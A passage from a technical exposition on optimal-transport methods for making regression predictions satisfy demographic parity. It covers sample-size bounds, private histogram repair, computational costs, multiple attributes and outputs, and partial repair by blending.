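The size of the noise should suit the units and the computer's arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 50,000 are about 0.004 apart, so noise of 0.00001 added to a salary of that size is lost to rounding.

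### How close to parity the result comes

Let $N_s$ be the size of group $s$'s repair sample, counting both halves. For any two groups, Chzhen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KS distance of the repaired model}\bigr]\;\le\;\frac{6}{\sqrt{\min(N_s,N_{s'})+1}}.$$

The expectation averages over the random samples, and the KS distance is for the whole population, not just the test data. The bound holds for every base predictor and every distribution of features and outcomes. A badly trained model therefore gets the same fairness guarantee as a good one, but its predictions will be just as inaccurate after the repair.

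This is possible because the guarantee concerns ranks, and exact ranks without ties are uniform in every group, whatever the model predicts. The groups' repaired predictions can therefore differ in distribution only to the extent that their estimated ranks are not uniform, which happens because the ranks are estimated from a sample. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality bounds this error. For $m$ independent draws from any distribution, the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution function and the true one is on average at most $\sqrt{\pi/(2m)}$. Here $m = N_s/2$.

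To guarantee an expected KS distance of at most 0.05, we need $6/\sqrt{N+1}\le0.05$, or about 14,400 people in the smaller group's repair sample. Halving the target distance requires about four times as many people.

| Expected KS distance | Smaller group's sample needed for the guarantee | Sample per group at which this is the typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3,600 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 14,400 | 1,200 |
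| 0.02 | 90,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.01 | 360,000 | 30,000 |

The last column comes from the large-sample theory of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. With $N$ people from each of two groups, the expected distance is about $1.74/\sqrt N$, so the guaranteed bound is roughly three and a half times larger than it needs to be. One reason is that the proof adds the largest error in one group to the largest error in the other, although these seldom occur at the same rank and in opposite directions. The proof also doubles each group's error unnecessarily. As written, its steps give a constant of 7.1 instead of 6, but without the doubling they give about 3.5. The stated bound is therefore correct, and about 5,000 people per group are enough to guarantee 0.05.

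A reasonable minimum for a target KS distance of 0.05 is 1,200 people per group, plus some margin, because 0.05 is only the average at that size. About one repair in twenty would have a KS distance above 0.078.

The guarantee can be nearly useless for small groups. Le Nhat and colleagues, who repair only the predictions above a threshold, use law-school records of 22,342 students, of whom 1,701 are non-white. They hold out a fifth of the records for testing, train a random forest on 70 per cent of the rest and use the other 30 per cent for the repair. The repair sample therefore includes about 408 non-white students. For a full repair with that sample, the guarantee is that the expected KS distance is at most 0.30, while the large-sample calculation gives about 0.06. In a simulation, Le Nhat and colleagues found that a moderate repair sample was enough to bring unfairness among predictions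 above the threshold close to zero.

Chzhen and colleagues also bound the gap between groups after averaging the repaired model's distribution over all possible repair samples. The largest gap is then at most $2/(\min(N_s,N_{s'})+2)$, and it is exactly zero when the two samples are equally large, because a new score is equally likely to take any position among the scores in the rank half. This result looks much stronger than the bound with the square root because averaging lets errors from different samples cancel. For example, one repair sample may put too many members of group A above 50,000 and another too few. An organisation that fits one repair and uses it for a year keeps that one sample's errors, so the bound with the square root is the relevant one.

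### How accurate the result is

Accuracy, unlike parity, depends on the base predictor. Chzhen and colleagues compare the repaired model $\hat g$ with the best fair rule $g^*$ and show that

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat g-g^*|\;\lesssim\;\max\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{b_n}},\;\;\sum_s\frac{p_s}{\sqrt{N_s}},\;\;\sqrt{\frac{K}{N}}\right\},$$

where $K$ is the number of groups, $N$ is the number of people used to estimate the group shares, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant that depends on the data. The term $1/\sqrt{b_n}$ is the error of a base predictor trained on $n$ people. For linear regression with a fixed number of features, $b_n$ grows in proportion to $n$; for more flexible methods it grows more slowly. The sum is the error from estimating each group's distribution of predictions, and $\sqrt{K/N}$ is the error from estimating the group shares.

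If the repair sample reflects the population, the last two terms are about the same size. With 10,000 people and group shares of 0.25 and 0.75, both are about 0.014, leaving out the constant. Repair data without outcomes are usually plentiful, so the base predictor's error tends to be the largest term, and further effort is best spent on improving that predictor.

Small groups matter much less for this bound than for parity. If 400 of the 10,000 people belong to group A, group A contributes 0.002 to the sum and group B contributes 0.010, so the total hardly changes, but the fairness guarantee weakens to 0.30. A model can therefore be close to the best fair rule on average and still treat a small group quite differently.

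The bound requires the true expected outcomes $f^*$ in each group to have a density between two positive constants. The upper limit matters when turning scores into ranks, because if many people have nearly the same score, a small error in a base prediction changes a person's rank a lot. The lower limit matters when turning ranks back into scores, because where few people have similar scores, a small error in rank changes the score a lot. This is likely to be a problem for high salaries, where the 99th and 99.5th percentiles may differ by tens of thousands. Chzhen and colleagues concede that the lower limit is a strong assumption. They believe a condition on the moments of $f^*$ could replace it, and their experiments went well without it. They consider the upper limit necessary.

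The base predictor must also make large errors only very rarely at almost every combination of features and group. Because the accuracy bound has an unspecified constant, you can't use it to calculate planning numbers like those for parity, but it does show which source of error will dominate as the samples grow.

### Could another fair method do better?

In *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, Kazuto Fukuchi proves that, under certain conditions, no other method can improve on the rate at which post-processing's error falls as the amount of data grows. This includes methods that work towards parity from the start.

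The proof uses minimax error. Take a set of populations that the data might come from. An algorithm's worst-case error is its expected squared error in the least favourable of them, and the minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any algorithm achieves. Let $\mathcal E_n$ be the minimax error of ordinary regression with $n$ observations, and let $\bar{\mathcal E}_n$ be the minimax error of fair regression, measured from the best fair rule. The theorem is

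$$\mathcal E_n\;\le\;\bar{\mathcal E}_n\;\le\;C\left(L^2\sum_s p_s\,\mathcal E_{n_s}+\left(\frac{\tilde n}{\ln\tilde n}\right)^{-\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}\right),$$

where $n_s$ is the number of observations in group $s$ and $\tilde n$ is the smallest value of $n_s/p_s$.

The left-hand inequality means that fair regression is at least as hard as ordinary regression. Chzhen and colleagues had already noted that in some populations $f^*$ itself satisfies parity, so finding the best fair rule means finding $f^*$. Post-processing achieves the error on the right-hand side. The first term is the ordinary regression error, multiplied by $L^2$ because a transport map with slope at most $L$ can stretch an error in the base prediction by a factor of $L$. The second term is the error from estimating the maps. Its exponent depends on how well simple functions approximate the maps ($\alpha$) and how quickly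 the number of such functions grows as the approximation improves ($\beta$).

If every group has a reasonable share of the data and the map error is the smaller of the two errors, both sides of the inequality fall at the same rate as $n$ grows. Repairing a regression method that has the best possible rate then gives a fair method that also has the best possible rate. The constants may differ, so another fair method could still have half the error at every sample size.

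Besides densities for the base predictions, the theorem has these conditions:

- The set of populations must be broad enough that the learner knows nothing in advance about how features relate to outcomes or how the groups differ. The possible regression functions must also form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is in the set too.
- The slope of every transport map must lie between $1/L$ and $L$.
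- The base predictions must satisfy a Poincaré-type inequality: the variance of any smooth function of them is at most a constant times its average squared slope. Predictions in two clusters with an empty gap between them violate this, because a function can be 0 on one cluster and 1 on the other and have a slope only where there are no people.

These conditions are weaker in some respects than those of Chzhen and colleagues. The density does not have to stay between fixed limits, and the base predictor needs only a small average squared error.

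The paper also presents its rate as an improvement on the earlier bound, which cannot fall faster than $n^{-1/2}$, but the earlier bound is for absolute error and the new one is for squared error. The new map error falls like $n^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma+1)}$, where $\gamma$ is the smoothness of the maps (roughly, how many derivatives they have). With $\gamma=2$ and 10,000 observations, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new map error is about 0.0006. Its square root, which is comparable to an absolute error, is 0.025, whereas the earlier bound gives 0.01. The advance is therefore more in the weaker assumptions and the proof of optimality than in the rate.

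Estimating the maps is usually the easier part. The maps take one number as input, but the regression function may depend on many. For a function with smoothness 2 that depends on five variables, the minimax squared error falls like $n^{-4/9}$, which is about 0.017 at 10,000 observations and far above 0.0006. (The paper's formula for this rate omits a factor of 2 from the numerator of the exponent.)

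The theorem covers a different algorithm from the sorting procedure, one that trains the regression on half of the data and uses the other half to fit smooth maps, each of which is the slope of a convex function. The fit must preserve a property of the barycenter: the base predictions that lead to a given repaired value must average to that value when weighted by group share. The paper acknowledges that enforcing this property may be computationally hard and leaves open how fast an approximate version converges. Its fairness guarantee is also only asymptotic, so it offers no counterpart to the figure of 14,400 people.

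### Protecting the people in the repair sample

The sorted lists contain predictions for real people, and the repaired model can reveal them. In the small example, group A's repaired predictions jump where the original prediction reaches 31 and 38, which are the predictions for two people in the rank half. Anyone who can try enough inputs and see both the original and repaired predictions could recover those values.

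Xian, Li and colleagues prevent this with differential privacy in *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024). A method is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing one person in its data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor is about 1.11, so an observer learns very little about whether a particular person was in the sample.

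Their method replaces the sorted lists with histograms. It divides the range of predictions into $k$ equal bins and finds the fraction of the sample in each combination of group and bin. It then adds Laplace noise with scale $2/(n\varepsilon)$ to each fraction, where $n$ is now the size of the whole repair sample. Measured in people, the scale is $2/\varepsilon$ for any sample size, which is 2 people per bin at $\varepsilon=1$ and 20 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Noise can make some fractions negative, so the cumulative totals may decrease from one bin to the next. The method replaces these totals with a nearby nondecreasing sequence and clips it to lie between 0 and 1.

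A linear program then finds the barycenter of the noisy histograms and the optimal transport maps to it. The maps are random, so a person in bin 12 might move to bin 14 with probability 0.7 and to bin 15 with probability 0.3. This splits people with equal scores between destinations, so the method needs no separate tie-breaking noise. These later steps use only the noisy histograms, so they reveal nothing more about the sample. The base predictor must be trained privately too, and the range of predictions must come from prior knowledge, not the data.

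Choosing the number of bins involves a trade-off. Apart from constants, logarithms and the base predictor's own error, the method adds to the mean squared error about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}+\frac{k}{n\varepsilon}+\frac1k.$$

The terms come from sampling, privacy noise and rounding each prediction to the middle of its bin. More bins reduce the rounding error but leave fewer people in each bin, which makes the histogram less reliable. When sampling error outweighs the privacy noise, the best number of bins grows like $n^{1/3}$. The bound on the KS distance has sampling and privacy terms but no rounding term, because rounding everyone's predictions in the same way does not separate the groups. Fewer bins therefore always favour parity, which is exact with a single bin because everyone gets the same prediction.

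Xian and colleagues tested the method on the same crime data as Feng and colleagues, and on the undergraduate grades of 21,983 law-school applicants in four racial groups. They used 70 per cent of each data set for the repair, and the smallest groups in that portion had 679 communities and 628 applicants. The privacy level made little difference except at $\varepsilon=0.1$ or with very many bins.

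At $\varepsilon=0.1$ on the grades data, 36 bins gave lower error than 60 at almost every level of fairness. This may be because using more bins leaves fewer people in each, so the noise distorts the counts more. The noise has a scale of 20, while the smallest group averages 17 people per bin with 36 bins and 10 with 60. With so much noise, a repair that aims for exact parity partly matches the noise, which raises the error without making the groups more alike. Xian and colleagues found that allowing a small KS distance can give a better result in this case.

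The single-bin repair had a mean squared error of 0.6772 on the grades data. This is probably higher than the error from the best constant prediction, because the method predicts 2.5, the middle of the 1-to-4 scale, instead of the average grade.

All these experiments used the true outcomes in place of the model's predictions. This isolates the error that the repair adds, so the reported errors exclude the base predictor's own mistakes. Real predictions are usually less spread out than outcomes, so the best number of bins could be different for them. Trying several bin counts and keeping the best one uses the data again, and Xian and colleagues warn that this can break the privacy guarantee unless the selection is also private.

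## Why transport on a line is cheap, and where the saving ends

Repairing single-number predictions needs no optimisation software. Sorting two sets of numbers and pairing them in order minimises the total squared distance between paired numbers. The earlier sections relied on this fact, which can be proved by considering just two pairs of points.

### Sorting gives the cheapest match

Take two predictions $x_1\le x_2$ and two destinations $y_1\le y_2$. We can match them in sorted order, or cross them by sending $x_1$ to $y_2$ and $x_2$ to $y_1$. When we expand the squares, the same four squared terms appear in both totals and cancel, which leaves

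$$\bigl[(x_1-y_2)^2+(x_2-y_1)^2\bigr]-\bigl[(x_1-y_1)^2+(x_2-y_2)^2\bigr]=2(x_2-x_1)(y_2-y_1)\ge0.$$

Crossing therefore never costs less, as in the earlier example where swapping two destinations raised the total loss from 90 to 234.

For larger groups, we can start from any one-to-one matching and repeatedly uncross two pairs that cross. A swap never raises the total cost and always reduces the number of crossed pairs, so the process must end, and it ends in sorted order. Ten people can be matched with ten others in about 3.6 million ways, and sorting finds one with the lowest total cost without comparing them. If the groups have different sizes, the same argument works on fractions of people. With two people in one group and three in the other, we can split each of the two into three equal parts and each of the three into two, then match the six parts from each group in order.

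In two dimensions the difference becomes $2(x_2-x_1)\cdot(y_2-y_1)$, where the dot is an inner product. This can be negative, and no single ordering of the points determines in advance which matching has the lower cost. A matching can also be suboptimal even when no swap of two destinations improves it. For example, suppose three points on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees are each sent 80 degrees forward, to destinations at 80, 200 and 320 degrees. Swapping any two destinations raises the total cost, but reassigning all three in a cycle, so that each point moves 40 degrees backward, makes it much lower. An algorithm for the plane has to look for such cycles, which can involve any number of points.

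### What the computer no longer has to do

A general solver for discrete transport starts with a cost matrix, which lists the squared distance from every member of one group to every member of the other. For two groups of 10,000 people, the matrix has 100 million entries and takes about 800 megabytes in standard double precision. The solver then solves a linear program with one unknown per entry. Generali Lince and colleagues use an exact method whose worst-case running time grows like $n^3\log n$, so doubling the number of points can make it take more than eight times as long.

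The one-dimensional repair needs no cost matrix or linear program. Chzhen and colleagues give its preparation time as order $N\log N$, the same as sorting, so doubling the sample slightly more than doubles the time. For a new person, the repair finds the rank of their score by binary search, which halves the remaining list at each step and takes about 20 comparisons for a list of a million scores.

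EquiPy, the Python package by Fernandes Machado and colleagues, normally measures unfairness by comparing quantiles on a grid. Its exact option solves an $N\times N$ linear program, although sorting would give the same answer with less computation.

The computational advantage of working on a line grows with the number of groups. On a line, the barycenter is a weighted average of the groups' quantile functions, however many groups there are. In several dimensions, two groups still need only one transport problem, because each point of the barycenter is the weighted average of a matched pair. With three groups, each point averages one point from every group, and three groups of 1,000 people have a billion such combinations. The usual linear program grows exponentially with the number of groups. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing*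 that exact barycenters are NP-hard to compute in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

*Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho, 2024) gives lower figures of $n^3\log n$ for linear programming and $n^2$ for entropic regularisation, which blurs the matching slightly to make it faster to compute. Here $n$ is the number of points in each distribution, and the figures leave out the number of distributions.

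### Why it also needs less data

The repair estimates only the distribution of the scores, not of the features, so a model with 500 features needs no more repair data than a model with five. The number of features doesn't appear in Chzhen and colleagues' bound on the KS distance.

The number of outputs does affect how much data we need. Li and colleagues use a known bound on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between a distribution in $k$ dimensions and a random sample of $n$ points from it. If the tails are not too heavy, the squared distance shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$ for $k$ below 4 and $n^{-2/k}$ for $k$ above 4. Halving the bound takes four times as many people when there are up to three outputs, but 32 times as many when there are ten. By these bounds, the statistical saving lasts until the fourth output, whereas the computational saving ends at the second.

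### Measured running times

Generali Lince and colleagues timed five methods on one desktop processor and averaged ten runs. The times are in seconds.

| Data set | One-dimensional repair | Same, with guessed group | Two-dimensional method | FairReg | FRAPPÉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.35 | 9.84 | 0.12 |
| Synthetic, 10,000 points | 0.001 | 0.003 | 7.23 | 48.77 | 11.43 |
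| Law School | 0.003 | 0.050 | 30.86 | 109.91 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.004 | 0.031 | 92.25 | 159.55 | 0.27 |

Only the one-dimensional repair in the first column uses a person's true group when it predicts. The other methods work in the group-unaware setting. The two-dimensional method transports pairs of numbers, a predicted outcome and a measure of how likely the person is to belong to each group. FairReg restricts predictions to a grid and finds the rule by stochastic optimisation, and FRAPPÉ trains a neural network to add a correction to the base prediction. On the Law School data, the one-dimensional repair is about 10,000 times faster than the two-dimensional method, mostly because the two-dimensional method solves a harder problem. The 0.003-second runtime is available only to organisations that can use the group label.

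One way around this, shown in the second column, is to guess each person's group and then sort as before. This is nearly as fast, but it leaves much of the gap between the groups.

Generali Lince and colleagues label these figures model training times. Three milliseconds is very little time to train a base model, so the figures probably cover only the repair.

The advertised speed-up of up to 28 times over FairReg comes from Communities and Crime, the smallest of the four data sets. The speed-up falls to 3.6 times on Law School and 1.7 times on Adult because the computing time for exact transport grows quickly with sample size. FRAPPÉ was the fastest of the three specialised group-unaware methods on all the real data sets, but its predictions were less accurate.

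A separate test varied the number of points. The middle column gives the exact transport step alone, and the last column gives the whole repair.

| Points | Transport step (seconds) | Whole repair (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 1.49 | 2.36 |
| 10,000 | 12.85 | 14.76 |
| 20,000 | 95.92 | 100.21 |
| 50,000 | 2,705.94 | 2,718.59 |

With 50 times as many points, the transport step takes about 90,000 times as long, so its running time grows roughly like $n^{2.9}$. Between 20,000 and 50,000 points the time rises by a factor of 28, more than the 17 expected from $n^3\log n$ growth, perhaps because the cost matrix no longer fits in fast memory. An ordinary computer sorts 50,000 numbers in a few milliseconds. However, an organisation computes the transport only once per repair, so even 45 minutes may be acceptable.

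For larger samples, Generali Lince and colleagues split the data into random batches, solve the transport problem exactly on each batch, and average the resulting maps. They tried this on 200,000 synthetic points. The reported times cover only the transport step.

| Batch size | Transport time (seconds) | Mean squared error | Remaining Wasserstein-2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 | 4.153 | 0.005 |
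| 500 | 4.37 | 4.131 | 0.006 |
| 5,000 | 244.59 | 4.128 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 1,021.26 | 4.127 | 0.005 |

Batches of 50 have an error only 0.6 per cent higher than batches of 10,000 and leave the same gap. The comparison does not include an exact solution at 200,000 points, which would take more than two days to compute if running time kept growing as it did earlier. Batches suit this problem because it has only two dimensions. Fifty points describe a two-dimensional distribution tolerably well but would describe a 20-dimensional one badly.

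### Several protected attributes

Suppose an employer wants parity by sex, ethnicity and age. The direct approach treats every combination as a separate group, so two sexes, six ethnic groups and four age bands make 48 intersectional groups. The predictions are still single numbers, so the computer only has to sort 48 lists. Finding enough people is harder. By the earlier estimate, a typical KS distance of 0.05 requires about 1,200 people per group, or 57,600 in all if the groups are equally large, but in practice some combinations will be rare.

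EquiPy instead repairs predictions for one attribute at a time, using each result as the base predictor for the next repair. Each step compares only the groups of one attribute, so each group's list of predictions stays long. Fernandes Machado and colleagues also value being able to see what each step changes and to set a different degree of repair for each attribute.

In *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, the paper behind the package, Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) state that the order of the steps doesn't matter and that the result equals the intersectional repair. They derive this from the associativity of barycenters on a line, which means that one can find the barycenter of three distributions by combining two of them and then combining the result with the third, using the appropriate weights. They note that associativity fails in several dimensions.

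But associativity doesn't establish the claim about sequential repair. The argument works only if the step for sex starts from the barycenter of the men's ethnic groups and the barycenter of the women's. That step instead starts from one pooled distribution for men and one for women, which usually differ from those barycenters.

Two attributes with two values each are enough to show the difference. Suppose the four combinations of sex and origin are equally common. Men of origin 1 and women of origin 2 have predictions around 60, and everyone else has predictions around 40. Within each sex and each origin, half the predictions are near 60 and half near 40, so neither single-attribute repair changes anything, in either order, and the intersectional groups remain 20 apart. The intersectional repair would move everyone to around 50. Hu and colleagues measure total unfairness by adding the gaps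 for the separate attributes, so on their measure the original predictions are perfectly fair.

The order can also matter, as in this table of invented predictions for six people. The last two columns give the result of each order, averaged over the coin tosses that break ties.

| Person | Base prediction | Sex, then origin | Origin, then sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, origin 1 | 60 | 47 | 39.25 |
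| Man, origin 1 | 50 | 35 | 28.5 |
| Man, origin 2 | 40 | 25 | 39.25 |
| Woman, origin 2 | 34 | 47 | 46 |
| Woman, origin 2 | 20 | 35 | 30.5 |
| Woman, origin 1 | 10 | 25 | 30.5 |

Repairing for sex first happens to give the two origins the same distribution as well, so the second step changes nothing. Repairing for origin first also equalises their distributions, but the step for sex then makes them differ again. Origin 1 ends with an average of 32.75 and origin 2 with 38.6, a gap in the opposite direction to the original.

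The order doesn't matter if the attributes are independent and each only adds a constant to predictions that otherwise have the same distribution in every combination of attributes. Each step then removes its own attribute's constant and leaves the other unchanged. The order can matter if the attributes are correlated or interact.

Real data can fall between these cases. Fernandes Machado and colleagues predicted the logarithm of income from US census records and repaired the predictions first for ethnicity, then for sex. They measured each gap as the largest Wasserstein-1 distance between a group's predictions and those for the whole population.

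| Stage | Ethnicity gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| Base predictor | 0.437 | 0.347 |
| After the ethnicity step | 0.047 | 0.338 |
| After the sex step | 0.073 | 0.034 |

The sex step increased the ethnicity gap by about half, though it stayed 83 per cent below its starting value. This is probably good enough for an organisation that cares only about each attribute separately. But Hu and colleagues' own argument for considering several attributes is about their intersections. They cite face recognition systems that performed worst for women with darker skin, and they warn of "fairness gerrymandering", in which a model looks fair on a few chosen groups but is unfair to their subgroups. A sequential repair doesn't protect against this. The intersectional repair is safer where there is enough data for every combination, because parity for every combination implies parity for each attribute. If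 some combinations are too small, an organisation that uses the sequential repair should at least compare predictions across the larger ones afterwards.

### Several outputs

When a model predicts several numbers for each person, parity requires the joint distribution of those outputs to match across groups. Repairing each output separately may not achieve this. Li and colleagues give the example of a college that predicts each applicant's chance of accepting an offer and of completing the degree.

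Suppose half the applicants in group A score 0.8 on both outputs and half score 0.2 on both. In group B, half score 0.8 on the first output and 0.2 on the second, and the other half score the reverse. Each output on its own has the same distribution in both groups, so repairing the outputs separately changes nothing. But a college that requires more than 0.6 on both outputs admits half of group A and nobody from group B.

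A joint repair has to match points in the plane. The squared distance between any applicant in A and any applicant in B is 0.36, so both ways of pairing the types give the same average squared distance. If the groups are equally large, one pairing sends half of each group to (0.8, 0.5) and half to (0.2, 0.5). The average squared movement is 0.09, compared with 0.18 for predicting (0.5, 0.5) for everyone. The other pairing has the same average squared movement, but it preserves the second output and sets the first to 0.5 for everyone. Squared error therefore gives no basis for choosing between the pairings, although the choice would matter a great deal to individual applicants.

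The theorem for one output carries over. Li and colleagues show that, if the outputs have a density in each group, the fair rule closest to the original model transports each group to the multivariate barycenter. Without ranks, though, there is no simple formula for the map. Their algorithm approximates it in four steps:

1. Solve the transport problem between every pair of groups.
2. For each person in the sample, find the average destination in every group, and average these using the group shares.
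3. Pool the resulting points from all groups to form an approximate barycenter.
4. Transport each group to that barycenter.

On a line, the second step gives the exact repair formula, because a person's destination in another group is the score at the same rank. In several dimensions, the pooled points are an approximation, and their weighted squared distance to the groups is at most twice the minimum. Five groups require ten pairwise problems and five final ones.

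New applicants have no rank to look up, so their repaired outputs need another approximation. Li and colleagues use kernel regression, which averages the repaired outputs of people in the same group and gives more weight to those whose original outputs were similar to the applicant's.

Li and colleagues tested the method on classifiers and on image representations, which are lists of numbers that summarise a picture. The representations had 128 numbers for one set of face photographs and 512 for another. Repairing each number separately left the demographic groups visibly apart in plots of the representations. Repairing the numbers jointly brought the groups much closer and gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy in later classification tasks. With so many dimensions, the sampling bound guarantees almost nothing about new data, so the evidence for the method there is empirical.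 They acknowledge that they have no convergence analysis. They also didn't test regression models with several numerical outcomes, which would be the closest counterpart to the salary model.

Slicing is another way to return to the line. It projects the points onto a random direction, computes the one-dimensional distance by sorting, and averages the result over many directions:

$$SW_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[W_2^2(\theta_\#\mu,\theta_\#\nu)\bigr],$$

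where $\theta_\#\mu$ is the distribution of $\mu$ projected onto the direction $\theta$. In the college example, projecting onto either axis gives a distance of zero, as separate repairs do. On the diagonal, where the two outputs are added together, group A splits into a high half and a low half while everyone in group B lands on the same point. The average squared distance over all directions is about 0.065, so slicing detects the difference that separate repairs miss.

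Nguyen and colleagues compute barycenters under this distance by gradient descent, using on the order of $n\log n$ operations per direction at each step. The sampling error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions. Slicing removes the cost matrix but still requires optimisation, and its barycenter generally differs from the one that minimises squared prediction error. The "marginal fairness" in the paper's title means that the barycenter is about equally far from each of the distributions it averages, which is unrelated to demographic parity. The experiments cover three-dimensional shapes, image colours and autoencoders, so how well slicing would repair regression models remains to be tested.

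### Using the distance during training

One-dimensional transport takes so little compute that a training algorithm can recompute it many times. *OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) uses it in gradient boosting, which trains a model as a sum of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The method adds a penalty to the training loss equal to $\lambda$ times the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two groups' current predictions. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on parity.

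To grow the next tree, the algorithm needs to know how the penalty responds to a small change in each prediction. If $z_i$ is a prediction in group 0, which has $n_0$ members, then

$$\frac{\partial W_2^2}{\partial z_i}=\frac{2}{n_0}\bigl(z_i-T(z_i)\bigr),\qquad T(z)=Q_1(F_0(z)).$$

Here $T(z_i)$ is the prediction at the same within-group rank in group 1. The formula is this simple because a small enough change in a prediction doesn't alter anyone's rank, so the matching stays the same. In the earlier example with five people per group, a prediction of 24 in group A is matched to 36 in group B. The derivative is $\tfrac25(24-36)=-4.8$, so raising that prediction reduces the penalty. For group B the sign is reversed, so lowering a prediction reduces the penalty. The second derivative is the constant $2/n_0$.

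Two approximations make this work with trees. The algorithm holds the other group's predictions fixed while it calculates each derivative. It also uses smooth estimates of the distribution functions, because people in the same leaf have tied predictions, and at a tie the derivative from above differs from the derivative from below.

The main experiments used 1,000 trees. If each tree needed Generali Lince and colleagues' exact transport step at 20,000 points, the transport alone would take about 27 hours.

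Unlike a one-dimensional repair, the trained model doesn't need the group label to make a prediction. The trees use only the features, so they can narrow the gap between groups only by treating some combinations of features differently. This also means that training moves predictions towards parity on the training data, but offers no guarantee for new people like the one the repair provides.

Shilova and colleagues compared their method with a barycenter repair on the Communities and Crime data. For each method, they ran 100 random configurations and chose the one with the best score, weighted three-quarters on accuracy and one-quarter on the Wasserstein-2 distance. All values are multiplied by 100.

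| Method | Mean absolute error | KS distance | Wasserstein-2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 9.0 | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| OT-FairBoost | 13.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Barycenter repair | 14.0 | 5.9 | 1.4 |

OT-FairBoost had a higher combined score than the barycenter repair, 89.7 against 89.1, but the difference is smaller than the reported variation between test folds. If we use the KS distance as the fairness measure in the same formula, the barycenter repair leads by 88.0 to 87.6. OT-FairBoost's main advantage here is that it achieves a similar result without the group label at prediction time.

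On FairJob, a data set of more than a million job advertisement records, ordinary boosting took 12.3 seconds to train, OT-FairBoost took 243.2 and the barycenter repair took 244.8. These times aren't comparable with the desktop timings above, because they are for a classification task on a 16-core workstation. The repair's time is surprising, because a computer can sort a million numbers in well under a second. Most of it must come from other parts of that implementation, so it isn't a reason to avoid the sorting procedure.

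### Repairing the features instead

A more ambitious use of transport changes the features before a model is trained on them. Gordaliza and colleagues (2019) move each group's feature distribution to a common Wasserstein barycenter. If the resulting distributions matched exactly, every model that used only those features would satisfy parity, so the same repaired data could be used for a salary model, a promotion model and any later model.

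This gives up the convenience of working on a line. The crime data have 128 features, so the transport takes place in 128 dimensions, with a cost matrix and an approximate barycenter. By the sampling bound that Li and colleagues use, halving the squared distance between the sample and the true distribution would take $2^{64}$ times as many communities. The true distribution may have a simpler structure than the bound allows for, but there is no guarantee that it does. Prediction also still requires the group label, because each group has its own map for a new person's features.

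Small remaining differences can matter because a flexible model may use them. As Shilova and colleagues point out, repairing features doesn't in general guarantee that a model trained on the repaired data will be fair. The college example shows this if we treat its two outputs as features $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, but the product $(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$ is 0.09 for everyone in group A and −0.09 for everyone in group B, so a model that uses the product can separate the groups perfectly.

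Feature repair also minimises the wrong quantity for a regression model. It keeps the squared movement of the features small, even for features that don't affect the prediction, and a small change to an important feature can still move a predicted salary by thousands. The proof that the barycenter repair loses the least accuracy applies to movements of the prediction itself, so it doesn't cover repaired features.

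## Choosing how much of the gap to close

The accuracy lost to full parity depends on how far apart the groups are compared with the model's other errors. In the Californian income data, Wang and colleagues found that aiming for parity removed more than 90 per cent of the gap between White and non-White adults on held-out data. $R^2$, the share of the variation in income that the model explains, fell by only 0.0078 from 0.5817.

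In one of their simulations, enforcing parity more than tripled the mean squared error, from 1.14 to 3.67. Three groups, with shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, had constants of 1, 3 and 5 respectively added to their outcomes, plus noise with a variance of 1. The weighted variance of the constants is 2.44, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in error, so a better base predictor would hardly help.

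Full parity can also close gaps that nobody minds. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, note that employers report medians and quartiles under British and EU pay-transparency rules, and that American lending audits usually compare approval rates at a cut-off. They also argue that parity may distort predictions heavily even when the groups differ only in the upper tail. The barycenter repair distorts less than this suggests, because it changes nothing at ranks where the groups already agree. But closing gaps at ranks that no decision depends on still reduces accuracy.

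### Blending the original and the fair prediction

The simplest partial repair averages the base prediction and the fully fair one. Chzhen and Schreuder proved that, with the right weights, it is also the most accurate. If a rule may keep at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the original unfairness (again the weighted sum of squared distances to the barycenter), the best one is

$$g_\alpha(x,s)=\sqrt\alpha\,f^*(x,s)+(1-\sqrt\alpha)\,g^*(x,s),$$

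and it adds $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$ times the full price of parity to the mean squared error.

In the running example, with group shares of 0.25 and 0.75, full parity adds 13.2 to the error. Setting $\alpha=0.25$ gives the base and fair predictions a weight of one half each. Someone in group A with a base prediction of 24 and a fair prediction of 33 gets 28.5, and the person at the same rank in group B goes from 36 to 34.5. The gap between them falls from 12 to 6, and the added error is 3.3.

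No rule does better than blending. To show this, we can treat the groups' quantile functions as a single point and define squared distance as the weighted squared movement of the predictions. The base predictor is then $\sqrt{13.2}\approx3.63$ from the nearest point with parity. A rule that keeps a quarter of the squared unfairness is at most half that distance from parity, or 1.82. By the triangle inequality, it must be at least 1.82 from the base predictor, which is a squared distance of 3.3. Blending moves in a straight line toward the nearest point with parity, so it moves exactly 1.82.

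| Squared unfairness kept ($\alpha$) | Gap kept at every rank | Added error | Share of full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 90% | 0.13 | 1% |
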